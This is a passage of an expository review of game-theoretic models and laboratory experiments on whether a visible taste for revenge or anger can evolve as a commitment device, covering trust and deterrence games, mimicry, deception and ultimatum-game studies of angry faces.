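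Their solution relies on repeated dealings in small groups. Suppose that the two players swap roles from time to time, and that the partner expects the truster to treat him as he treats the truster now. Let δ be the weight that he gives to the next such occasion, which is lower if it is unlikely or far off. Cooperating gives him 1 now and δ + δ² + δ³ and so on later, while betrayal gives him 2 − v/c now and nothing later. He cooperates if

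δ > (c − v)/(2c − v)

With an unvengeful truster, δ has to be above one half. If c is 0.5, a temper of 0.25 lowers the requirement to one third, and a temper of 0.4 lowers it to one sixth. A mild temper, which doesn't deter strangers, can therefore be enough to make people cooperate if they already have some reason to. If there are enough of these people, the gain from extra cooperation exceeds the loss from taking revenge, and tempers can grow in small steps. Group members can also warn one another about a cheat and avoid him, which hurts him while losing them little. This lowers c within the group, so a milder temper is enough to deter cheating.

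Friedman and Singh compare this part of group life to scaffolding, because a temper that has grown past c also works on strangers. The argument depends on how often members deal with one another. If everyone's δ is well above one half, partners cooperate anyway and a temper brings no benefit. If everyone's δ is close to zero, a mild temper is not enough. Temper grows only in groups where δ falls between these extremes for many relationships, and the model does not show how common such groups were.

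### Mimics

A vengeful temper that is profitable also attracts mimics. Suppose that v is 0.6, that trembles happen 5 per cent of the time, and that partners almost always judge temper by appearance. Ignoring his own trembles, an avenger who trusts people earns about 0.87. Someone who looks just as vengeful but never takes revenge earns about 0.90, and someone who is openly meek opts out and earns 0. The mimic therefore does slightly better than the avenger, and much better than he would if he showed his real temper.

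Friedman and Singh compare real avengers and people who only look vengeful to two species of butterfly. Monarchs feed on milkweed, which makes them toxic, and birds learn to avoid their markings. Viceroys, an unrelated species, have almost the same markings and benefit from the birds' caution without having to eat milkweed. But as Viceroys become common, hungry birds do better by tasting butterflies and spitting out the unpleasant ones. The two species can then coexist if Monarchs survive being spat out. Similarly, partners in the trust game may start testing people who look vengeful, and real avengers would then have to take revenge more often.

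In the mixed equilibrium of the 2009 model, partners misjudge some people, but nobody can learn to look more vengeful than he is. Friedman and Singh acknowledge that an unvengeful mutant who could do so would have an advantage, and that this problem remains open for large populations without groups. Models in which deception itself evolves take the question further.

Mimicry is hard to keep up within a small group because members deal with one another often, talk, and soon learn who really takes revenge. The difficulty is with outsiders, whom each member meets rarely or only once. Friedman and Singh suppose that outsiders can tell which group someone belongs to and know its reputation. Each member benefits from a reputation for vengefulness but would rather leave the revenge to the others. Their companion paper *Negative Reciprocity* calls this a free-rider problem, since the whole group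 shares the benefits while the avenger alone bears the burden.

The proposed solution is a group norm that members should have a temper of strength n towards outsiders. Members who fall short lose status, which lowers their material payoff because status affects access to things such as home sites and marriage partners. In the model, this loss is (n − v)²/2t, where v is the member's actual temper and t is the group's tolerance. By lowering v by a small amount, a member saves that amount on each act of revenge but loses (n − v)/t times as much through status. He therefore stops when his temper is t below the norm. With a norm of 3 and a tolerance of 1, members have an actual temper of 2, so the norm has to be higher than the temper the group needs.

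Because one member's lost status benefits another, enforcement does not lower the group's average payoff. Groups whose norms bring their members higher payoffs are assumed to spread those norms, by growing or by attracting imitators. Unlike the conditions that help a vengeful temperament get started, enforcement has to continue, because without it members would gradually take less revenge.

Outsiders can still pretend to belong to a feared group. Friedman and Singh suggest that groups can use signals that outsiders would be reluctant to copy, such as painful tattoos, or punish impostors. They mention Indian villages where codes of dress and decoration prevent lower castes from passing as higher ones. Such codes are much harder to enforce in large towns, where mimicry is more common. Under this solution, people have to recognise members of a vengeful group instead of vengeful individuals,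 which is easier only if the group can protect its signs.

Friedman and Singh assume that a group can see whether a member took revenge on an outsider and adjust his status accordingly, but revenge on strangers may happen far from home, and a member could lie about it. They also say they have not worked out how the whole distribution of tempers across groups would evolve.

*How Moral Codes Evolve in a Trust Game* (2015) is a later model of the same game in which partners cannot see tempers at all. Taking revenge leaves avengers worse off, and they are treated no better than anyone else. Their share gradually falls until betrayal is advantageous again, and neither revenge nor trust survives in the long run.

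The outcome changes if some trusters follow a moral code that requires them to share the cost of punishing betrayers and to warn one another about them. With c at 0.5, v at 1 and gossip that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which about 95 per cent of partners are trustworthy and 51 per cent of trusters follow the code. If each type grows in proportion to its success, the population slowly spirals away from this equilibrium. If people instead tend to choose whatever currently pays best, with some errors, the population settles near it, with about 89 per cent of partners trustworthy.

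Reliable gossip matters more in this model than the strength of the temper or the cost of punishment. When gossip is wrong 24 per cent of the time, the population settles with only about 54 per cent of partners trustworthy, and it reaches that state from a much smaller range of starting conditions. The model also assumes that trusters who follow the code can discipline anyone who listens to the gossip but won't help pay for punishment. Without such discipline, the code would soon disappear, according to *How Moral Codes Evolve in a Trust Game*. The group solution is therefore convincing for people whose neighbours can watch and sanction them, but it does not explain how revenge could survive among strangers without such a group.

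## What selection favours when preferences are visible, hidden or faked

Friedman and Singh's results come from one game and a few formulas for how well people read tempers. Other economists have looked for results that hold across many games. Most of them use the indirect evolutionary approach and assume a very large population whose members meet in random pairs. In a game with unequal roles, such as the deterrence game, chance decides who is the defender. These economists reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about whether people can see each other's preferences and which preferences can arise by mutation.

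### Hidden preferences

Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, summarise two results from 2001 for cases where people cannot see each other's preferences. Ok and Vega-Redondo found that selection favours preferences that match material payoffs. Ely and Yilankaya found that people at least come to behave as if they cared only about those payoffs.

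Alger and Weibull's proof of a similar result starts with a rare mutant in a population of self-interested people. These residents cannot recognise him and almost never meet mutants, so they behave as before. Since their behaviour is fixed, no choice can earn him more than the one a self-interested person would make. Conversely, if the residents' tastes lead them to act in ways that lower their own material payoff, a self-interested mutant earns more and spreads.

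Alger and Weibull's result covers only mutants who would never make a choice that a self-interested person might also make, so it does not rule out vengeful preferences. Suppose every defender is vengeful and every challenger stays away. Nobody takes revenge, so a meek defender and a vengeful one both keep 4. Alger and Weibull report that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved that stable hidden preferences must lead to a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and that an equilibrium is certain to be stable if each player would lose by changing his plan. The vengeful population is in a Nash equilibrium, but a defender would lose nothing by giving up his plan to retaliate. His taste for revenge can therefore persist only while no challenger tests it. If one challenger in twenty seizes the prize by mistake, vengeful defenders average 3.65 and meek ones 3.8, and the taste for revenge starts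 to disappear.

These results also depend on random meetings and large populations, and they can change in small groups like Huck and Oechssler's. If carriers of a new preference meet each other more often than by chance, as relatives do, other preferences can spread even when hidden. Alger and Weibull derive a kind of Kantian morality rather than a wish to harm anyone. A person with this preference gives some weight to what he would earn if others acted as he does.

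*On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) drops another assumption, that people have correct beliefs about how others behave. In its game, two players take turns to stop or pass. If the first player stops at once, he gets 1 and the second gets 0. If he passes and the second player stops, the first gets 0 and the second gets 2. If both pass, the first player can take 3 and leave 1, or pass again, which gives him 2 and the second player 4. Selfish players expect others not to pass, so they stop at the first opportunity and never find out that they are wrong. Altruists, who want the largest total, always pass. If altruists are a share q of the population, an altruist averages 3q over the two roles and a selfish player averages 0.5 + q, so altruists do better when q is more than a quarter.

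Wrong beliefs would not help avengers in the same way. In Gamba's model, selfish players harm themselves by their own mistake. But if challengers wrongly believe that all defenders are vengeful, the mistake protects meek defenders as much as vengeful ones.

### When a visible taste is hostile and when it is friendly

Preferences that others can see may change how they act. Consider two firms that each choose how much to produce and earn 12 minus their total output on each unit. If both care only about profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Suppose one firm's manager slightly dislikes the rival's success and makes 4.2 units. If the rival still made 4, the first firm's profit would fall by 0.04. But a rival that knows about the dislike cuts its output to 3.9, and the first firm earns 16.38.

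Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, distinguish the direct effect of a taste, through the agent's own choices, from its indirect effect, through the other side's behaviour. A small departure from self-interest has a negligible direct effect, because the agent was already close to his best choice, but its indirect effect may be much larger. In a companion paper they proved that in almost every game where choices vary smoothly and players see each other's preferences, some amount of almost any kind of departure benefits the agent. A purely self-interested population is therefore almost never stable under those conditions.

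The theorem does not determine whether the departure will be hostile or friendly. Possajennikov (2000) answered this for games in which a player who chooses x against an opponent who chooses y earns x(a − x + cy). When one player does more, the other's best response is to do less if c is negative (strategic substitutes) and more if c is positive (strategic complements). If each player cares about his own payoff plus some weight times the other's, the stable weight is c/(2 − c), as Heifetz and colleagues restate the result. The table gives two examples with a = 12, the first being the case of the two firms.

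| | Substitutes, c = −1 | Complements, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested players choose | 4 | 8 |
| They each earn | 16 | 64 |
| Stable weight on the other's payoff | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Players with this weight choose | 4.5 | 9 |
| They each earn | 13.5 | 67.5 |

With substitutes, a hostile player does more because doing so hurts the other player, who responds by doing less, which benefits the hostile player. With complements, a friendly player does more because doing so helps the other player, who also responds by doing more. The first mutants gain in both cases, but once everyone has the stable taste, hostility leaves them all poorer and friendliness leaves them all richer. Alger and Weibull speculate that hunting big game in teams would therefore have favoured more altruism than gathering scarce food.

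The hostile taste in this result is spite, because the rival has done nothing wrong. Someone might also deliberately give an agent this taste. In a 1987 model by Fershtman and Judd, which Alger and Weibull describe, the owners of two competing firms choose how to pay their managers, and each does better by rewarding sales as well as profit. By their formula, each firm in the example would make 4.8 units and earn about 11.5, less than if neither owner had tried to gain an advantage. The scheme works only if each manager knows how the other is paid.

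### Visible toughness in a game of Chicken

Chicken, which biologists call the hawk–dove game, is a contest in which each side would rather yield than collide. Alger and Weibull use these payoffs:

| What a player earns | Other stands firm | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Stands firm | −1 | 4 |
| Yields | 0 | 2 |

When two self-interested players meet, each stands firm with probability 2/3, and they earn 2/3 on average. A mutant who always stands firm, and whom others recognise, earns 4 against them, because they yield for 0 rather than collide for −1. Banerjee and Weibull showed in 1995 that a population of self-interested players is unstable whenever the game offers a "bully" action like this one, where the player who takes it earns more than an opponent who makes the best reply.

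As tough players become more common, they collide with one another more often. If their share is m, they earn 4 − 5m on average, while ordinary players earn 2(1 − m)/3. The two are equal when m is 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Everyone then earns 2/13 on average, less than a quarter of what they earned before any players were tough, and about 62 per cent of meetings end in a collision, up from 44 per cent.

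The tough player's commitment works because others can see it. Unlike an avenger, he stands firm whether or not anyone has wronged him, and he gains by taking from people who would have been willing to share.

### How much visibility is enough

Heifetz and colleagues also consider players who see each other's type in only some encounters. Their example is over-optimism, which makes people exaggerate the return to their own effort and so work harder. If the true return is 100 and the choices are moderately strong substitutes (c = −0.5), selection leads to an exaggeration of 5.3 when types are always visible, 2.6 when they are visible half the time and 0.5 when they are visible in one encounter in ten. The bias disappears only if types are never visible.

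A taste for revenge cannot shrink gradually in this way. In the deterrence game, a taste too weak to make the defender retaliate deters nobody, while a defender with a stronger taste loses the full 3 whenever a challenger fails to recognise him. Suppose that challengers can tell a defender's type with probability p and otherwise learn nothing, and that one challenger in ten cannot be deterred. In a population of meek defenders, who get 0, a rare avenger averages 6.3p − 3, so he does better than they do only if p is above about 48 per cent.

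Once most defenders are vengeful, revenge needs much less visibility to persist. Challengers who cannot tell a defender's type then assume he is vengeful and stay away. Avengers average 3.3. A meek mutant averages 3.6(1 − p), since he keeps the prize unless challengers see his type. He earns less than the avengers when p is above about 8 per cent. A population in which people are hard to read could therefore stay vengeful for a long time, even though it could not have become vengeful under those conditions. Friedman and Singh's threshold problem likewise concerns how revenge gets started.

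### When every preference can arise

Possajennikov let preferences depart from self-interest only by placing a fixed weight on the other player's payoff. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed any preference over the outcomes of a game with finitely many actions. They found that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable population must behave efficiently, meaning that no other behaviour would give everyone a higher payoff if they all adopted it. Efficient behaviour is stable if it is also the only best reply to itself.

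The proof relies on what Arthur Robson called the secret handshake. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. At first everyone defects and gets 1. Then a few mutants arrive who want to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them. They recognise each other and get 3 when they meet. With everyone else they defect and get 1, as the residents do. They never do worse than the residents and sometimes do better, so they spread. Mutants of this kind can enter any population that behaves inefficiently.

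The two spiteful firms are vulnerable for the same reason, although Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's theorem doesn't strictly cover them because output can take any value. Mutants who held their output to 3 when they met each other would earn 18 instead of 13.5. Spite survives in Possajennikov's model because no mutation can produce this behaviour.

Once the cooperative mutants have taken over, they defect against anyone they can see is going to defect. This protects them, because a defector earns 1 from them while they earn 3 from each other. It resembles revenge but doesn't lower their own payoff, since cooperating with a defector would earn them 0. Efficiency alone also gives no reason to expect revenge that lowers the avenger's payoff, because the only inefficient outcome in the deterrence game is when a defender retaliates.

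### Preferences that depend on the opponent's type

A person who can see someone's preferences may also respond to the preferences themselves. Herold and Kuzmics cite an experiment by Charness and Levine in which workers reacted differently to the same wage depending on whether the firm had meant to pay well but been unlucky or had meant to pay badly but been lucky. Herold and Kuzmics therefore use nearly the same model as Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, but let a player's preferences depend on his opponent's type.

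Preferences that depend on other people's preferences can contradict each other. Suppose a spiteful man is happy exactly when his neighbour is unhappy, and the neighbour is happy exactly when the spiteful man is happy. Then the spiteful man is happy exactly when he is unhappy. Herold and Kuzmics avoid this by first giving each type a label and then defining how it ranks outcomes against every other label.

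With these preferences, a behaviour need not be efficient to be stable. If people can nearly always see each other's types, any behaviour that everyone shares can be stable, as long as it gives each player a higher material payoff than he could guarantee himself against the most hostile opponent. The proof uses a type that follows the established behaviour with its own kind and tries to minimise the material payoff of any other type. Because mutants are rare, they nearly always meet residents, who hold them to that guaranteed minimum, while residents nearly always meet each other and get the higher payoff. Punishing mutants may harm the residents too, but it happens too rarely to matter.

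In Chicken, a player can guarantee himself 0 by yielding, even against an opponent determined to hurt him. Everyone yielding, which gives each player 2, can therefore be stable, but so can everyone standing firm 80 per cent of the time, which gives each player only 0.08. Reformers with a secret handshake cannot move the population to a better custom, because the residents recognise and attack them. Almost any custom can therefore be stable in this game when preferences are visible, including very wasteful ones.

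Selection can also work against people who treat everyone alike. Newcomers might behave exactly like the residents towards everyone present, but be disposed to treat an absent type differently. They would earn as much as the residents, so their numbers could grow by chance. If they would love and give way to the absent type, it could then arrive and exploit them. Herold and Kuzmics use this argument to show that in many games, preferences that ignore the opponent's type will not last.

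Indiscriminate avengers have a more immediate problem, which is that avengers who pardon each other can displace them. Suppose that every defender in the deterrence game is vengeful and one challenger in twenty seizes the prize by accident. With the fights that follow, each person averages 1.775 over the two roles. Now add a few avengers who pardon each other but treat everyone else as before. When two of them meet, the challenger takes the prize without a fight, and each averages 2. They do no worse against the others, so they spread, and retaliation against one's own kind disappears.

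The type in Herold and Kuzmics's proof is hostile to outsiders because of what they are, before they have done anything, which is closer to xenophobia than to vengefulness. Herold and Kuzmics mention a model by Sethi and Somanathan (2001) that is nearer to revenge. In that model, a person's kindness or spite depends on his opponent's, and certain reciprocal types are stable under some conditions. The theorem shows that such types could last, but it gives no reason to expect them rather than the many others that could also last.

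Herold and Kuzmics argue that observing such complicated preferences requires only that people with different preferences look different. Their argument works for traits with fixed outward signs, but not when people can change how they look.

### When the ability to deceive evolves too

If displaying a taste had no drawback, anyone could claim to have it, and others would learn to ignore the display. Behaviour would then return to an equilibrium of the material game, according to an argument that Heifetz and colleagues attribute to Acemoglu and Yildiz. They also mention Frank's answer that faking has a hidden drawback. A person who could consciously control his blushes might also react more slowly to predators, because blushing and reacting to predators involve the same automatic responses.

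Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let selection determine how much deception there is. Each person inherits a set of preferences and a level of cleverness, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two people of unequal cleverness meet, the cleverer one has some chance of deceiving the other. If he succeeds, he sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what he will do. If he fails, or the two are equally clever, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium. Deception is very powerful in this model, since the victim believes even a story that no honest person would tell.

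They find that efficient behaviour is still the only kind that can be stable in nearly all games, because equally clever mutants can recognise each other and use a secret handshake. But being efficient is no longer enough. For most games in which players have some way to punish, the exact condition is that

g ≤ c

where g is the most that someone could gain by departing from the efficient behaviour while others kept to it. The effective cost of deception, c, is the cost of a level of cleverness divided by its chance of deceiving the least clever, taken at whichever level makes this lowest.

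In the prisoner's dilemma above, g is 1, because defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3. Suppose there is one useful level of cleverness, and it lowers the payoff by 0.3. If it deceives half of the naive, c is 0.6, a deceiver earns 3 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.2, and cooperation breaks down. If it deceives only one in five, c is 1.5, a deceiver earns 2.9, and cooperation is stable. When cooperation is stable, nobody in the population is clever, because cleverness lowers a deceiver's payoff by more than deception raises it.

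Heller and Mohlin use punitive preferences to prove that efficiency can be stable. When an opponent takes the efficient action, residents are indifferent between doing the same and punishing him, and when he doesn't, they strictly prefer to punish. Deceivers defeat them by convincing them that there is nobody to punish. In the deterrence game, the deceiver would more likely be a defender who pretends to be vengeful. When one challenger in ten can't be deterred and avengers are well established, a perfect mimic earns 3.6 and an avenger earns 3.3. The mimic would lose this advantage if faking lowered his payoff by more than 0.3 per encounter. That is small compared with a prize worth 4, so real avengers could survive even if faking carried only a small penalty.

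When c is too low, most games have no stable outcome. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle between periods when nearly everyone is naive and plays efficiently and periods when cleverness varies and play is inefficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also cannot be stable if people who are not being deceived sometimes fail to see each other's preferences, even rarely, no matter how much deception burdens the deceiver.

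Naive and clever people can coexist in games of pure conflict. In one example based on rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Being clever lowers a player's payoff by 1, but clever players always beat naive ones. If one person in ten is naive, everyone gets −0.9 on average, whereas everyone would average 0 if nobody were clever. The naive nearly always lose, and the clever give up about as much to be clever as they would have lost by being naive. An ability to read and mislead others can therefore persist without making anyone better off.

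### Reputation in place of direct observation

People who cannot see someone's temper may still know what he has done before. Heifetz and colleagues note that if an encounter lasts several rounds, players can reach the same equilibrium by adjusting to each other's actions, without seeing any preferences. This is plausible for competing firms, whose output is visible in every round. A deterrent threat leaves less evidence, because when it works nobody sees it carried out. A defender whom no one has attacked has the same record whether he is meek or vengeful. If one challenger in ten cannot be deterred, even a defender known to be vengeful has a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten encounters without having to retaliate.

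Avengers may therefore want to publicise the revenge they take. Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, model this in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Punishers cooperate, but they give up 1 to lower a defector's payoff by 3 and another 1 to announce the punishment. Fearful defectors cooperate with anyone who has announced a punishment and defect against everyone else. Fearless defectors always defect.

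Suppose the only cooperators in a very large population are punishers, who make up a share s, and a share d are fearless defectors. Punishers then earn 1 − 4d, fearless defectors earn −s and fearful defectors earn s. If half the population are punishers and a tenth are fearless defectors, punishers earn 0.6, fearless defectors −0.5 and fearful defectors 0.5. The fearless defectors die out fastest, which raises the punishers' earnings further. If all the defectors were fearless and punishers made no announcements, punishers and defectors would both earn −0.5.

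Announcements also reduce the free-rider problem. Both kinds of defector exploit cooperators who don't punish, because fearful defectors spare only people they know to be punishers. With these payoffs, punishers earn more than non-punishing cooperators whenever fearful defectors outnumber fearless ones. The benefit of punishing goes to the punisher, whereas in Friedman and Singh's groups it goes to every member.

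This model leaves out people who falsely claim to have punished someone, which is a serious omission. A convincing liar would gain the same protection as a real punisher without the losses that punishing involves. A record of past revenge is therefore a good substitute for observing someone's temper only if others can check the record.

### Visible revenge and visible honesty

Commitments influence other people more easily when preferences are more visible, but the commitment need not be to revenge. In these models, visibility also favours spite towards competitors, generosity towards partners, toughness in the game of Chicken and hostility to outsiders. Which disposition spreads depends on the game and on which preferences mutation can produce.

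In the trust game, visible preferences can remove the need for revenge. Alger and Weibull report that Güth and Kliemt (1998) found that trustworthiness can be evolutionarily stable if others can observe it. A visibly honest partner gets 1 because trusters trust him, while a visibly dishonest partner gets 0 because they opt out. Where most partners are honest, a vengeful truster has only accidents to avenge, and he earns less than a forgiving one. But where most trusters are visibly vengeful, dishonest partners cooperate out of fear and earn as much as honest ones. Visibility could therefore favour either honesty or revenge, depending on which became common first.

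Visible honesty has no such advantage in the deterrence game. A challenger known to respect other people's prizes gains nothing from it and passes up prizes he could safely take from meek defenders. Better visibility therefore favours revenge more clearly when people are defending something others want than when they are looking for trading partners.

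## Anger in the laboratory: can others see it coming?

Frank proposed that anger works as a commitment device. For it to do so, others must be able to tell whether a person will retaliate before they decide how to treat him, and they must treat him better if they expect retaliation. Experimenters have tested these two requirements separately, mostly with the ultimatum game.

### Picking out the refusers

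The most direct test of the first requirement is in *Predictably Angry*, a 2014 working paper by van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues that appeared in a journal four years later. They ran the first half of the study in Tilburg with 131 pairs of players. Before the responders knew what game they would play, an experimenter photographed each of them with a neutral expression and filmed them reading aloud instructions for changing a printer cartridge, then acting out a list of emotions.

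Each proposer could offer a responder in another room either €2 or €5 out of €9. Sixty-nine proposers offered €2, and 20 responders refused it. Nobody refused €5. Webcams filmed some of the responders as they decided, so that software could measure how angry the offer made them.

The second half took place in Amsterdam, where observers were unlikely to know anyone from Tilburg. Each observer saw 20 pairs of responders who had received the €2 offer. One of each pair had refused it and the other had accepted, and the observer had to say which had refused, so guessing would be right half the time. Of the 284 observers, 128 saw photographs and 156 saw silent clips, all taken before the game. Nobody saw the webcam film. The experimenters picked four answers at random and paid €5 for each correct one.

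| Pairs | Correct answers, photographs | Correct answers, clips |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 54.8% | 51.7% |
| Refuser in the angrier half of responders | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| Refuser in the angriest quarter | 61.8% | 58.4% |
| Refuser in the calmer half | 47.5% | 45.4% |

The advantage with photographs is small but very unlikely to be luck. The abstract of the published version, *Predictably angry* (2018), describes it as 10 per cent better than guessing, or about 55 correct answers in 100 instead of 50. For roughly 70 per cent of the responders, most observers were right, so a few easy faces don't explain the advantage. Observers who saw a photograph for one second did as well as those who saw it for five.

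Observers who watched the clips did no better than chance. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that irrelevant cues in the moving faces distracted them. When the refuser was one of the calmer responders, these observers were wrong more often than right, so something in the clips misled them.

### What set the refusers apart

Facial asymmetry was the best predictor of refusal. An observer who always picked the person with the less symmetrical face in each pair would have been right 69 per cent of the time. Observers used this cue but gave it too little weight. Asymmetry can be a sign of problems in early development, and van Leeuwen and colleagues tentatively suggest that such problems might also make impulses harder to control.

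The evidence that anger made these people refuse is weaker than the table implies. The software obtained usable readings from only 25 responders as they saw the €2 offer, and only six of those refused it. The six looked angrier on average than the other 19, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Van Leeuwen and colleagues then looked for facial traits that predicted anger among the 25, found that only asymmetry did, and used it to estimate the anger of the remaining 44. For most responders, "angriest" in the table therefore means "least symmetrical", and the higher accuracy for angry refusers may show only that observers notice asymmetry. Van Leeuwen and colleagues report in the published version that responders who were angrier at a low offer were more likely to refuse it, but other researchers have found that frowning at unfair offers did not predict refusal.

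The responders also played a second game, in which they said beforehand which offers they would accept. Observers tried to pick out those who would have refused €2, and were right 50.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Asymmetry didn't predict what responders said they would accept. If people can foresee refusals from a face at all, they seem to foresee the ones made in the heat of the moment. This fits Frank's theory, which is about angry reactions rather than decisions made in advance.

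### Would recognition at this level pay?

Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that even a slight ability to recognise refusers can matter. They cite evolutionary models in which a little information about responders is enough for fair offers to spread. Their own figures suggest that a little information would not be enough in the game they ran.

A proposer who offers €2 keeps €7 if the responder accepts, while one who offers €5 is certain to keep €4. Offering €5 earns more on average only if the chance that the responder would refuse €2 is above about 43 per cent. In Tilburg it was 29 per cent. If a proposer could classify individual responders as accurately as the observers judged photographs, someone who looked like a refuser would refuse €2 about 33 per cent of the time, so the proposer should still offer €2. At the 61.8 per cent accuracy that observers reached with the angriest quarter,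 the chance of refusal would be 40 per cent, which is still too low to justify offering €5. At the 69 per cent accuracy possible using asymmetry, it would be 48 per cent, and the proposer should offer €5.

Even if proposers did offer €5 to everyone who looked like a refuser and €2 to everyone else, refusers would need enough extra €5 offers to make up for the €2 offers they turn down. At 54.8 per cent accuracy, refusers would earn €2.74 on average and accepters €3.36. The two types would earn the same at 62.5 per cent accuracy, so the angriest quarter would almost break even.

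These calculations overstate in one way how well people can judge a stranger's temper from his face, because it is easier to compare two faces side by side than to judge one alone. But they also use the least information anyone is likely to have. People who have worked with someone for a year know much more about his temper than a stranger can learn from a photograph.

### Giving way to an angry face

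Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014), in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, tested whether proposers offer more to someone who looks angry. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, describes the procedure in *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*. In an online experiment with 870 participants, proposers divided $1. Before making an offer, each saw a clip of a woman with an angry or neutral face and a written demand for 50 or 70 per cent of the money. The woman was an actress, and the experimenters wrote the demands.

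When the responder demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered her more if her face was angry than if it was neutral, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50 per cent. Reed and DeScioli explain that responders often refuse offers of less than half even without threatening to, so a demand for half is already believable. A demand for 70 per cent is much less believable. A proposer who meets it keeps 30 cents, while one who offers half keeps 50 cents if the responder accepts. Meeting the demand therefore earns the proposer more on average only if she would refuse an equal split more than 40 per cent of the time.

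Reed and DeScioli take the contrast between the two demands as evidence that anger makes threats more believable, rather than swaying proposers in some other way. But simple intimidation could produce much the same pattern, because a proposer who already meets a demand for half has no reason to offer more, however intimidating the face.

Proposers also offered more after seeing the angry clip when the experimenters told them it showed a "typical responder" and not their own partner. They may have taken the clip as evidence of how responders in general would behave. If so, they were not reading a particular person's commitment, which the theory requires them to do.

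Another paper, *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, objects that the experiment doesn't make clear what an angry face commits a person to doing. It proposes that the face signals how much physical force the person is about to use. It compares this with bodybuilders, who look strong on stage but don't frighten the audience because nobody expects them to attack. On this account, the proposers were following a habit learned face to face, since nobody could use force over the internet.

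### Faked anger

The actress's anger was posed, and Reed told the Association for Psychological Science that he was surprised it had an effect "even though it was literally faked". The responders in Tilburg had also posed anger for the camera, and those who later refused €2 looked no angrier in these clips than those who accepted it. The two experiments suggest that people give way to a display of anger that doesn't distinguish real avengers from mimics. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that the actress never had to decide whether to refuse anything, so the experiment with her shows that looking angry works but not that it is an honest signal.

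In his talk *The Face Of Emotion*, Reed (2014) gave a reason to think that faking is limited. He cited findings that fewer than 10 to 15 per cent of people can move certain facial muscles at will without feeling the associated emotion, or keep them still while feeling it.

Hugo Mercier replied from the audience that this doesn't solve the evolutionary problem. Even if nobody could control his face, selection could still favour people whose faces showed anger whenever that helped them, whether or not they would act on it. He suggested that such signals stay honest because observers are vigilant and stop responding to people who don't act on their displays. David Rand added that people who can fake an emotion should do better among strangers, while those who can't should do better among friends. This fits Friedman and Singh's argument that mimicry is hard to keep up in small groups, but nobody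 at the talk had tested it.

Proposers don't seem to judge real responders well either. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe an experiment by Jaschke and colleagues (2013), who showed proposers photographs of responders and asked the responders for the smallest offer they would accept. Trustworthy-looking responders received better offers, although how trustworthy they looked was unrelated to the smallest offer they would accept. Dominant-looking responders would accept smaller offers than others, but proposers did not offer them less.

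### Later experiments

Research since then has not settled when an angry face helps. *The Impact of Threatening Facial Expressions on Negotiation* (Majidi and Borhani, 2025) cites earlier studies in which anger won concessions and others in which it made people less willing to concede. In the paper's own experiment, 47 students made offers in an ultimatum game to faces that software had made to look more or less threatening. They offered less to the more threatening faces.

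This result is the opposite of what Reed, DeScioli and Pinker found, but the study is not a close replication of theirs. The faces were still photographs without a stated demand, so a proposer could not know what would satisfy the person. The students also took part without pay. A threatening face on its own may simply make someone seem unpleasant to deal with.

The target of the anger also seems to matter. *Shall I Show My Emotions?* describes an experiment by Lelieveld and colleagues in which people conceded more when their opponent was angry at the offer, but not when he was angry at them personally. Schelling's point about threats may explain this, since anger at an offer implies that a better offer would end it, while anger at a person does not. *Shall I Show My Emotions?* also cites evidence that responders accept fewer offers from proposers who look angry, so a display meant to frighten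 someone can provoke him to retaliate instead.

In a widely cited 2008 study, Van Dijk and colleagues reported that anger backfires when an opponent has little to fear from it. Proposers offered fewer chips to angry partners than to happy ones when a refusal would have little effect on the proposers themselves. *Many Labs 5*, a project that repeated earlier psychology experiments, found an effect one ninth as large, significant under only one of three procedures. FORRT's *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining*, a page in a database of replications, records one mixed outcome and two failures for the original study. The evidence that anger backfires is therefore no stronger than the evidence that it works.

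### Is human revenge aimed at deterrence?

Even if anger sometimes deters, people may take revenge for other reasons. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, which summarizes a 2019 review of revenge research by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, the evidence suggests that people don't consciously think about deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. They punish strangers they will never meet again, fit the punishment to the offence rather than to the future harm it might prevent, and sometimes go far beyond the offence.

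The simplest reading is that the purpose of revenge is not deterrence. If it were, people would punish more severely when others are watching and a wrong is likely to be repeated, and stop when punishment can no longer influence anyone.

But a commitment device has to work without such calculation, because a defender in the deterrence game who first asked whether revenge would do any good would always give way. On this reading, people's indifference to consequences makes their threats credible. Reed and DeScioli point out that people don't need to know what an emotion is for. Disgust protected people from infection long before anyone knew about germs, and people still feel it towards a dead cockroach they know is sterile.

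The second reading easily explains why people punish in one-off encounters. It also fits their tendency to match the punishment to the offence, because others can predict what such an avenger will do. Excessive revenge is harder to explain, because harm beyond what is needed to deter only adds to the avenger's losses when deterrence fails. But if his threats usually work, he seldom has to carry them out, so selection against excess may be weak. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a tendency shaped by deterrence may have generalised badly to other situations, but adds that revenge may have other origins altogether. Almost any excess could be explained by bad generalisation, so excessive revenge is poor evidence for either reading.

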